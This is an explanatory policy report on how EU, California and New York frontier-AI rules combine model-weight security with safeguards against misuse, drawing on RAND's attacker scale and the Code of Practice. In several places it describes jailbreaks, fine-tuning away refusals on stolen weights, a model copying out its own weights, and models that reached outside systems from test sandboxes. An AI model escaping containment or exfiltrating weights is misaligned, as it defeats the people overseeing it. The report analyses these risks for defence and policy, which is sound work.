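# How frontier AI rules combine model-weight security with safeguards against misuse

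## Why stolen weights defeat deployment safeguards, and which rules apply

A few companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and sell access to them. A model that drafts contracts might also help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have begun to regulate these companies. Their rules cover both protecting the model from theft and preventing its ordinary users from getting dangerous help from it.

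A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and hold whatever the model has learned. They are stored as a file, which for leading models is terabytes in size, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. Anyone who has a copy and the computers to run it has the model. Weight security means the measures that protect this file from theft, leaks and tampering.

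Customers normally have no direct access to the model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, and the developer can place deployment safeguards at several points. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and uses separate filters to screen requests and answers. Staff and software monitor accounts for signs of abuse. For some dangerous subjects, a developer may vet users before giving them full access.

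### What a thief leaves behind

Most of these safeguards, including the filters, account monitoring and vetting, run on the developer's side, so a thief who copies the weights to another machine leaves them behind. Refusals are trained into the weights, so the stolen copy still has them, but the thief can train it further on examples in which the model complies, until the refusals fade. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that whoever obtains the weights could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained model at scale.

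Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It listed only two things a thief who has the weights still needs. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or less than $7 for a million words. The second is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights.

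The loss is also permanent. A developer can patch a hole in its filters and close the offending accounts, but it cannot recall stolen weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Weight security also depends on deployment safeguards, though less heavily. Some of the attacks on weights that RAND lists start at the public interface. An attacker could write a prompt that makes the server run malicious code, or query the model enough times to reconstruct it or train an imitation from its answers. RAND's benchmark for its middle security level therefore includes blocking suspicious queries and limiting the number of queries from one set of credentials. This means that monitoring a developer installed to prevent misuse also helps somewhat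 to prevent theft.

### Why the assumed attacker matters

An adversary assumption specifies which attackers a protection should withstand, including their skill, money, time and access. A developer can make different assumptions for its deployment safeguards and its weight security. A simple calculation shows what happens when it assumes much weaker attackers for weight security.

The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. Take one class of attacker and suppose that in a given year it has a 2% chance of beating the safeguards and a 20% chance of stealing the weights. Suppose also that the two are independent. If *s* is the first chance and *t* the second, the chance of at least one success is

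1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.216,

or 21.6%. Now make the safeguards perfect, so that *s* is zero. The answer is still 20%. Moving from good safeguards to flawless ones has bought 1.6 percentage points. If the developer instead leaves the safeguards alone and cuts the chance of theft to 1%, the total drops to 2.98%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a group with talented hackers may be good at both routes, and one that gets past the filters easily may never attempt theft. The result barely depends on this assumption, though. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one success is at least the larger of the two chances and at most their sum. That chance is therefore between 20% and 22% in the first case, and between 2% and 3% in the last.

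A more serious objection is that the people whom the safeguards target may not be able to steal the model. Someone with no technical training who asks a chatbot about pathogens has practically no chance of breaking into a data centre, so *t* is close to zero for that person. Weak weight security therefore matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. But if a more capable attacker steals the model and posts it online, the amateur can get an unguarded copy without having to beat either protection.

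At a minimum, therefore, a developer's assumptions about attackers should be consistent, meaning that it claims weight security against every class of attacker that it says its deployment safeguards can stop. A company fails this condition if it says its filters hold against well-funded terrorist groups but its weight security holds only against hobbyists, because a terrorist group could steal the weights and avoid the filters. Weight security can be stronger than the safeguards without breaking the condition. Consistency doesn't guarantee safety, because a state that neither protection could stop may still steal the weights and pass them on.

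### The RAND scale of attackers and security levels

Comparing the two assumptions requires a common way of describing attackers. RAND developed one from the literature and from interviews with about thirty experts in government, industry and AI companies. It sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5, by the attacks that a system at that level would probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to the protection of research know-how, which is harder to secure than a file because it also exists in documents and in people's heads.

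| Level | Attacker behind it | Team | Budget for the operation | Time | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited security expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One broadly capable person | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Own hacking infrastructure; no access to the target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Several months | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
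| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state institutions (OC4) | 100 people from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

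The rows describe rough ceilings on a continuous scale, and each class includes the abilities of those below it.

SL3 marks the boundary between private attackers and states. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The definition of SL2 includes no claim about insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 does not cover the routine work of a capable intelligence service. Eight of the 38 attack methods RAND examined are probably out of reach for everyone up to OC3 but feasible for the two state classes, so a developer that plans only for SL3 has no reason to defend against them. An employee whom a foreign service has recruited and equipped also seems to belong above SL3, since RAND counts human intelligence work among the skills of an OC4 team.

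"Likely" also allows for some failures. RAND's estimates of what attackers can do are for a single operation, and it warns that repeated attempts make it more likely that one will succeed. In another example with invented figures, if each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, ten attempts have about an 18% chance of at least one success. RAND says the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

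For each security level, RAND listed the measures it estimated to be the minimum, but said that the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL3 list includes a programme against insider threats, tight limits on the software that may touch the weights, and two independent layers of security. A developer could implement every measure on it and still have a forgotten, badly guarded copy of the weights somewhere. The experts agreed fairly well on the first two levels and argued over the details of the third. They disagreed deeply about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

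RAND built the scale for theft and explicitly excluded the misuse of legitimate access. A developer can use its attacker classes to state assumptions about both theft and misuse in the same terms, but the classes rank people mainly by their ability to break into systems. Getting dangerous knowledge out of a model takes other skills, and probably less money.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the top level of the scale, was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of what it would take, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft uses RAND's highest attacker class as its threat model and concentrates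 on whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

Its central idea is to cut the whole network off from the outside and keep the weights in enclaves within it that run only approved and signed code. A physical limit on bandwidth at the enclave's edge should keep the weights in even if every other measure fails. This is plausible because the file is so large. At one megabit per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, a terabyte would take about three months to leave. The same limit could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an adversary has poisoned.

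A network without outside connections cannot serve a model to customers over the internet. The draft accepts this because it is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from internal use than from sales. But deployment safeguards matter most for models that outsiders can use, and RAND saw no way to reach SL5 for those models without further research and development. A developer that serves the public cannot yet assume that its weights are safe from the most capable states, so it cannot rely on deployment safeguards against those states either.

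### The three rule sets

The main legal rules currently come from the European Union, California and New York. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," its term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, and a Code of Practice explains how to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both use the term "catastrophic risk." New York defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

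| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Act binding; Code voluntary | Binding state law | Binding state law |
| Developers and models | Providers that place general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large developers | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
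| Computing threshold | Over 10²⁵ training operations, the Act presumes systemic risk; the Commission can also designate models | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million a year for a "large" developer | Over $500 million a year for a "large" developer |
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models must comply by 2 August 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
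| Enforcing body | European Commission, through its AI Office | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and makes rules |

The thresholds differ, so a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls under the EU's presumption but outside both state laws. Obligations also depend on a company's finances. As the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), only large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, the document that describes how a company handles catastrophic risk and secures its weights. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must provide a shorter report before release and give notice of serious incidents, although its weights would be just as useful to a thief.

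AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois alongside California and New York as having enacted oversight of frontier AI based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

In the EU, a voluntary Code of Practice supplements a binding law, the AI Act. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, but it gives little detail on how. The Code supplies that detail, and a company that signs it can use it to show compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers remain free to use other appropriate methods. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the law and must make its own case to the AI Office. The safety and security chapter, one of the Code's three, covers both model-weight security and safeguards against misuse,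 and it describes the attackers that security must stop.

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters here, and Meta declined to sign. A year later, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

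### Attempts to change the rules by December 2026

The EU AI Act's timetable for general-purpose models has not changed. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concern deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers. Enforcement has also begun in practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum in November on its enforcement work.

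Congress might also override the state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in the House. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That ban would probably cover both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

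Senate negotiators wanted stronger federal duties in exchange. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would override state AI laws.

The White House, meanwhile, kept to self-regulation. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Such a pledge can add to the companies' commitments, but it cannot override a state statute.

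None of this had changed the state laws by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still arguing over whether the federal government should step in. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, which has shifted the politics (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bills the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the new one convenes in January. Unless the old Congress acts in its last weeks, the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

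## The EU duty to secure model weights

Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept a detailed version of the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, set out in Commitment 6 of the code's safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure so that the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable.

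This purpose clause ties security to the harm a theft could lead to. Precautions that are adequate for a model that writes good advertising copy may therefore be inadequate for one that could help a small group make a pathogen. The clause also covers more than theft. An employee who posts the weights online has made an unauthorised release, and an intruder who runs the model on the developer's own servers has gained unauthorised access without copying anything.

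The duty begins while the developer is still building the model and lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A developer that withdraws a model from sale must still protect any remaining copy of the weights, such as one on a backup server. However, the Code exempts a model once someone publishes the weights of a more capable one.

### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the threat actors its weight security should protect against. The Goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors." The Code introduces this list with "including," which its glossary defines as introducing a minimum, so a signatory can add threat actors but can't remove any.

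The signatory must also take into account the current and expected capabilities of its models. If it expects its next model to be far better at hacking than its current one, it can't base its Goal on the current model alone. Measure 6.1 doesn't mention the people whom the deployment safeguards should stop, so a signatory could write a Goal without comparing them with the people who might steal the weights.

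The developer states the Goal in the Model Report it gives the AI Office. The report also explains how the developer's security measures meet the Goal and how far they align with international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of such guidance but does not require developers to reach a particular RAND security level.

### The attackers every Goal must include

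For outside attackers the glossary gives figures. They match those of RAND's OC3 class, the attacker behind SL3, almost phrase for phrase.

| | Outside attacker in the Code | OC3 attacker on the RAND scale |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Non-state actors only | Anyone with this capacity |
| Team | Roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals | Ten experienced professionals |
| Time | Several months | Several months |
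| Budget for the operation | Up to €1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Infrastructure | Major, already in place | Major, already in place |
| Prior access | None | None |
| Insiders | Separate definition with no limit on team, time or money | Same class, with significant access and a far smaller budget |

A signatory's security against outsiders must therefore aim to stop about the same attackers as SL3. But RAND describes SL3 as "likely" to stop them, while the Code gives no probability, so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance of theft per operation meets the Goal.

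RAND classifies attackers by capability alone, while the Code's definition covers only non-state actors. Read literally, the definition excludes an intelligence service that assigns ten people and €500,000 to stealing a model's weights, though a defence that stops ten criminals with the same budget would probably stop ten intelligence officers too. The definition's budget ceiling also excludes a criminal group willing to spend €5 million on one target. A developer has to plan for such a group only if it counts as an "other expected" threat.

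The glossary sets no limit on the money, time or number of people behind an insider. Its examples are senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies out its own weights. The definition also covers accidental leaks.

This definition is wider than the insider class in SL3. An employee recruited and equipped by a foreign intelligence service seems to belong above SL3 on RAND's scale. The Code still counts that employee as an insider, because the glossary's limit to non-state actors applies only to outside attackers. The minimum set therefore covers a state that bribes an employee instead of breaking in over the network.

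No company can meet this part of the Goal if it is read literally, because a chief executive who decides to leak the weights can overrule most of the people who might prevent it. In practice, a developer will have to say which insiders its measures can stop, and the Code provides no scale for doing so.

The text covers outside attacks by states only under "other expected threat actors," a phrase the glossary doesn't define. A developer must consider this category but decides for itself which actors it expects. A leading company would struggle to argue that no state wants its weights. But it could write a Goal that covers only states' cheaper operations, and the text has no figure that would show such a Goal to be too low. The AI Office's best argument would come from the duty to consider the model's capabilities, because a Goal that leaves out states becomes less believable the more the model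 could do for an army or an intelligence service.

### From the Goal to the measures

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to take appropriate security measures to meet the Goal, including those in Appendix 4. Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a method. For instance, one objective is to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the method is a secure internal register. A signatory may use a different method, perhaps because its infrastructure is unusual, but that method must achieve the same objective and the signatory must justify it in the Model Report. The listed measures are a minimum, so a signatory whose Goal includes protection against state attackers must do more if those measures wouldn't be enough to stop them.

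*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in its recitals that "appropriate" measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The recitals also favour measures proportionate to the risk and encourage signatories to find more efficient methods that work at least as well.

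Developers may phase in the measures as a model's capabilities grow. This makes sense for a long training run, since an early, half-trained copy may be of little use to a thief. But capabilities can rise faster than security. A company may finish training a model in less time than it needs to install new hardware or vet a whole team, and the Code has no timetable linking particular measures to particular capabilities. The phasing applies only to the measures. The Goal has to account for expected capabilities, so a developer that expects a much more dangerous model next spring must consider before then who will want to steal it.

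### What each control prevents

Appendix 4 begins with routine office security, such as multi-factor authentication, phishing filters, rules for removable media and regular software updates. It then sets out more specialised controls for "unreleased" weights.

A register of every device and location that holds the weights keeps a developer from losing track of copies. *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, reports that AI companies still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects this to become rarer. A register can't stop a thief by itself, but a developer has to know where a copy is to encrypt or monitor it. The register helps against attackers of any strength because the developer can use it to find and delete copies, which leaves fewer to defend.

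Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer useless without the key. The appendix calls for at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores them apart from ordinary software. A billion machines each trying a billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try every 256-bit key, so a bigger budget doesn't help an attacker who has only the encrypted file and must guess the key. A state would instead try to steal the keys, or wait until the developer decrypts the weights to run the model. The appendix limits that exposure by allowing decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

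Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the operating system can read everything in memory, including decrypted weights. A trusted execution environment is an area that the hardware isolates, so that even the operating system can't read the data inside. It also produces a signed proof, called an attestation, of the code it is running, so the developer can release the decryption key only to an environment running approved code.

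An intruder with full administrator rights on such a server would still not have the weights. This control probably protects better than any other in the appendix against an attacker stronger than the one described in the glossary, though a state might find a flaw in the chip or tamper with it before delivery. The Code requires the control only "as appropriate," so a developer could argue that it does not need it.

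Some staff and software need access to the weights, and hardened interfaces limit what can leave through that access. The developer authorises only the people and programs that need it, reviews those authorisations at least every six months, checks the interface code for flaws and can cap the rate of output. If an interface lets out at most ten gigabytes a day, extracting a one-terabyte file takes a hundred days. But if the cap applies to each account and an attacker controls ten accounts, it takes ten days. An intruder with sufficient privileges might also switch off a cap that exists only in software. The physical bandwidth limit in the draft SL5 standard would be harder to defeat, but the Code doesn't require one.

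Background checks cover employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that guard them. These checks can expose a false identity or a criminal record, but they are weak against a researcher with a clean past whom a foreign intelligence service approaches after hiring. The appendix adds staff training, periodic integrity tests and a limit on how many people have access through unhardened interfaces. These controls are rather light for a class of attacker with no upper limit. The appendix doesn't list a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, which would make a lone insider's job much harder.

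The appendix calls for sandboxes to guard against the model itself acting as an insider. These are closed environments, such as virtual machines, where a model can run code without reaching the rest of the network. This isolation can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes cases in which its own models and OpenAI's gained access to other organisations' systems from test environments. A sandbox that contained an older model may also fail with a newer one that is better at hacking.

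Developers test whether their other controls work by red-teaming, which means having people attack their own systems. If a team of ten tries for a month and fails, that is some evidence that the systems can resist a group of that size, but very little evidence that they can resist a state. The appendix also calls for bug bounties, software that detects suspicious activity and a security team that responds to alerts. It calls for outside review only "if internal expertise is inadequate." The developer makes that judgement first, and a company with a large security department will rarely conclude that it needs outsiders.

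Appendix 4 has no equivalent of the two independent layers of security on RAND's SL3 list. A developer could therefore implement everything in the appendix, name the SL3 attacker in its Goal, and still have fewer precautions than RAND thought necessary against that attacker. The AI Office could object that the developer's measures don't meet the Goal, but it couldn't cite an Appendix 4 measure that the developer had left out.

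### Cheaper attacks and a fixed budget

The glossary defines an attacker by people, months and money, and these measures are consistent at human wages. Ten professionals who each work about 1,000 hours over six months supply 10,000 hours, which at an illustrative €100 an hour cost €1 million, the whole budget. The measures would no longer match if AI agents could do equivalent work for €5 an hour, because €1 million would then buy 200,000 hours, about as much labour as RAND's SL4 attacker has with 100 people working for a year. The agents wouldn't bring a state's legal cover or intercepted communications, however, and they might fail at the hardest parts of the job.

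The definition leaves open whether the headcount or the budget matters more when attackers use AI. "Roughly comparable" to ten professionals may describe the strength of the attack. In that case, the strongest attack developers must stop stays the same, but AI lets more people carry it out, perhaps including two amateurs with good agents. Alternatively, the definition may describe the attacker's starting resources. Ten professionals could then spend their million on agents, and the attacker that developers must stop would grow stronger every year without any change to the text.

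British evidence from November 2026 mostly fits the first of these readings, that more people are reaching the same ceiling. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, had seen the increase since September. The attackers were using agent software that others had written for authorised security tests, and running it with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The software works faster than people, searches exhaustively and costs little.

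But the NCSC found in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that the tools exploited no new weaknesses and did nothing that a typical attacker could not do. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools are also easy to detect, although the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier.

This is reassuring about which controls Appendix 4 requires, but less so about their timing. The NCSC warned that a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, can now be found in minutes. The appendix allows six months between checks of who may access the weights, so a key that the developer should have revoked in January could still work in June.

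Because AI agents cost little to run, attackers can also try repeatedly. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. The people who want to steal model weights may therefore stay the same, while more of them become able to try.

Defenders also have AI, and Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The fixes help only organisations that install them quickly. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

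Martin notes that Artex, one of the attack tools, was reportedly behind an October incident that compromised the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office receives Model Reports in which developers describe their security in detail, and those descriptions would help someone trying to steal model weights.

Stronger evidence that the upper limit of AI's hacking ability is rising came on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range, or practice network, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The range had no planted flaw. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advised organisations, among other steps, to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, whereas Appendix 4 requires only "regular" updates.

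The November finding was about tools that criminals were already using, while the December result came from testing advanced models on a practice network, which differs from a developer's real one. But criminals could get closer to the capabilities shown in that test by stealing an advanced model, which they could then use to steal another.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter the business systems of Anthropic, which signed the Code. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into sales, human-resources and IT systems.

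Anthropic confirmed limited access but said nobody had accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its Claude models. The accessed data included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

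Twelve hours is a small fraction of the several months that the Code gives its attacker, so the intrusion is good evidence that agents can quickly get through a leading AI company's outer systems. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, because sales and personnel systems should be easier to enter than the systems that hold a model, and Appendix 4 reserves its strictest controls for the weights. Anthropic's reply is the company's own account of what the agents accessed, and it doesn't address whether they could have reached the weights with more time or by targeting them.

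The stolen information could still help someone try to steal the weights. Pay records and private messages can reveal which employees have access and which are unhappy, and so whom to bribe or impersonate. Cathedral's route in also exposes a gap in Appendix 4, which has no entry specifically on suppliers' software. The appendix's general rules on access and updates apply, but a developer can't patch a flaw that only the supplier can fix.

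A same-day response like Anthropic's can be too slow for a developer that relies on detection to protect its weights. At one gigabit per second, an intruder can copy a one-terabyte file in a little over two hours. If an intruder had reached the weights, shutting it out the same day would have prevented the theft only if something else, such as a limit on output, had slowed the copying.

### Who should set the target

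The Code requires a developer's Goal to cover at least attacks by private groups, and lets the developer decide how much further to go. There are good reasons for this, since models differ in how useful they would be to a thief and developers know their own networks best. A regulator that set a higher minimum would also need to know what security measures meet it, and RAND's experts disagreed about what would be enough against states. Requiring SL5 might in effect ban public access to frontier models, since RAND saw no way yet to offer public access at that level.

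The later RAND work on research know-how also doesn't prescribe which class of attacker a company should plan for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such knowledge and describe the protection a company would probably need against each class.

Letting developers write their own Goal is a problem because they pay for security while other people bear much of the harm from a stolen model. Developers must also meet whatever Goal they write, which gives them a reason to write a modest one. A fixed minimum imposes similar demands on every signatory, so a careful company is less likely to be at a disadvantage to a careless rival. The Code's third draft set such a minimum at SL3.

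Experience in other industries supports prescribing security requirements rather than letting companies choose their own. In case studies of security rules for sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND found that successful regimes need security requirements, verification, enforcement and capable institutions. Verification is less useful if a company is checked against a standard it chose itself. The study also calls for proportionate rules, which suggests a minimum standard that rises with a model's capabilities. The level of that minimum could matter beyond Europe, because CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may influence global expectations of frontier developers.

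The purpose clause already limits how low a developer can set its Goal. If theft by a state would create an unacceptable risk, a developer can't satisfy Commitment 6 with a Goal that leaves out state attackers. But the AI Office would have to make that argument separately for each company, while a common minimum would settle the question for all of them.

There is a strong case for requiring a minimum level of security against private attackers, which the Code largely does, and a weak case for requiring it against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The main disagreement is over the routine operations of state intelligence services, the attackers used to define SL4. Requiring SL4 for the most dangerous models would be expensive and hard to verify. Without that requirement, a developer can offer its customers safeguards against very capable groups while its Goal leaves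 out many of the states that most want to steal the model.

A minimum standard expressed in people and euros also needs regular updating. When the Code came out in July 2025, its chairs and vice-chairs suggested reviews at intervals such as every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. The cost of an attack can change much faster than that. However, the AI Office could already interpret "ten experienced professionals" as ten professionals with the best AI tools they can get, without waiting for a new text. Under the recitals, the Code should be read in light of its purpose because AI develops so quickly.

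## The EU duty to prevent misuse, and the risk decision that joins it to security

The Code of Practice uses figures to describe an outside thief but gives none for people who misuse a model through the developer's own service, so each developer decides which misusers to plan for. Commitment 5 requires developers to implement appropriate "safety mitigations," the Code's term for deployment safeguards, throughout a model's life to keep its systemic risks acceptable.

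Both duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

### What "sufficiently robust" requires

Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and anyone with an account can attempt one. A fine-tuning attack trains the model to stop refusing such requests. The attacker needs either the weights or a service from the developer that lets customers train their own version of the model.

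Under the measure, developers must take into account the model's "release and distribution strategy", which does not include theft. A company that publishes its weights has to assume that strangers will fine-tune them. But a company that sells access only through its own servers, and offers no training service, can reasonably conclude that it mainly has to worry about jailbreaks, even though the measure also mentions fine-tuning attacks, which someone who had stolen the weights would use.

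The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard, including cleaning the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages or only to vetted users. All are examples, so a developer can leave out any of them if the result is robust enough. Weight security is stricter in this respect because the objectives in Appendix 4 are mandatory.

Few of these safeguards would still work on a stolen copy. Cleaning the training data would probably remain effective longest, because a model that wasn't trained on detailed work on enhancing pathogens lacks that knowledge, and the thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. The Code's example of data cleaning is about unwanted behaviour, not dangerous knowledge, but a developer could use it for both. A developer that can't stop a strong attacker from stealing the weights could therefore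 still reduce what the attacker gains.

The Code does not define "sufficiently" with a number. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Whether a filter is robust enough therefore depends on the harm it should prevent and who might try to cause it.

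### How the misuse attacker enters the assessment

The attacker first appears in the risk scenarios. Under Commitment 2, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios, which the glossary defines as situations in which the risk might materialise. The signatory chooses how many scenarios to write and in how much detail.

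However, a developer isn't completely free to choose which attackers its scenarios include. Appendix 1.3.3 lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" who might misuse the model among the possible sources of systemic risk. The Code's definition of the weapons risk also covers both lowering the barriers to entry, which matters most for amateurs, and increasing the impact an attacker can achieve, which matters most for people who could already do some harm, such as scientists in a state-backed weapons programme. A developer whose biological scenarios involve only amateurs has therefore addressed only the first of these effects.

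Under Commitment 3, the developer analyzes the scenarios. It collects outside information, for example from incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model. It then models how harm could occur and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate."

Under Appendix 3.2, the choice of attacker affects how a model must be tested. Testers must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario." Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out the most that a model can do, for instance with better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or further training. If the scenario involves a hobbyist, careful prompting may be enough. If it involves a government laboratory with its own machine-learning engineers, the testers should build tools and fine-tune the model as those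 engineers would. Without this requirement, a company could ask its model a few naive questions, get poor answers and declare it harmless.

Matching a strong attacker takes time. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Five testers working for 20 days put in 100 person-days, while ten people working on the same model for a year put in about 2,200. The testers partly make up for this because they know the model and should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. But a negative result after a month is weak evidence about what a patient, well-funded group could extract.

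The AI Office can check some of this itself. The Model Report has to describe how the testers elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. From those samples, it should be able to tell whether the testers questioned the model as expert weapons scientists would.

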